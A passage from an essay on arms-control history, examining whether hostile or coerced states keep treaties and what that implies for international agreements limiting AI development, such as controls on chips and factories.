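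Several agreements between hostile states count against him. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on the Partial Test Ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972, within three weeks of ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies three purposes of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. This helps explain why hostile states can reach agreements, since two governments can sign the same text for different reasons, and each may even think it got the better of the other.

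But Gray's claim is more convincing when we consider how much the agreements required. The test ban still allowed underground testing. The 1972 agreements limited defences that worked badly and froze missile numbers at a high level. The deep cuts of the INF Treaty and START I came when Gorbachev was already ending the Cold War, and the last of the START limits ended after Russia invaded Ukraine. So hostile states can agree, but mostly on limits that require them to give up little. An incident channel or a ban on AI-designed biological weapons would fit that pattern, unlike a halt to superintelligence.

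The weapons Gray had in mind are dangerous because a rival might use them, so good relations remove most of the danger. AI is different because two friendly countries could still lose control of a superintelligence. An agreement that became possible only after relations improved would therefore still be worth having, provided they improved in time.

### Promises made under pressure

One would expect a state forced into a limit to break it once the pressure eases, as Germany did. It accepted disarmament in 1919 under threat of renewed war, secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union during the 1920s, and openly rejected the limits in 1935, eight years after the last Allied inspectors left. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its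 air force used sarin in 2017.

West Germany is a counterexample. It gave up the idea of building a bomb under American pressure, and Germany still has none more than half a century later. The pressure came with protection that it continued to value, and its voters later turned strongly against nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the warheads on its soil under pressure and in return for money and assurances, and it has not built a bomb even since Russia's invasion. Physical steps help such commitments last, because a state that has handed over its warheads can't reverse the decision just by changing its mind. For AI, this is a reason to prefer limits on chips and factories to promises about research.

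Commitments that states make freely can also fail. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention voluntarily and cheated from the start. The United States left the ABM Treaty, and five of Russia's neighbours left the Mine Ban Treaty, when they thought their security required it. A conviction also lasts only as long as the people who hold it stay in power, unless officials, soldiers and opposition parties come to share it.

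Sweden and South Korea both agreed not to build nuclear weapons, but for different reasons. Sweden gave up its weapons research in the 1960s largely by choice, while South Korea gave up its plutonium plant under American pressure. Neither has built a bomb. But in 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium, and nothing similar has emerged about Sweden since it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This fits the idea that pressured states comply less fully, although South Korea also faced a much more threatening neighbour.

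There is no large-scale evidence on whether states that were coerced into a treaty comply less than states that joined willingly. The 2022 review compared treaties by subject, design and negotiating forum, not by why each state joined. Simply comparing compliance rates between the two groups would also mislead, because states usually coerce the governments that want a weapon most, and those governments would be more likely to cheat even if they had signed freely. There is also no known case of one great power forcing another to give up a technology that both considered decisive.

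An AI agreement that one side signed under pressure would probably need closer inspection than one both sides wanted. Inspection would probably also be harder, as it has been in Iran since the 2025 strikes.
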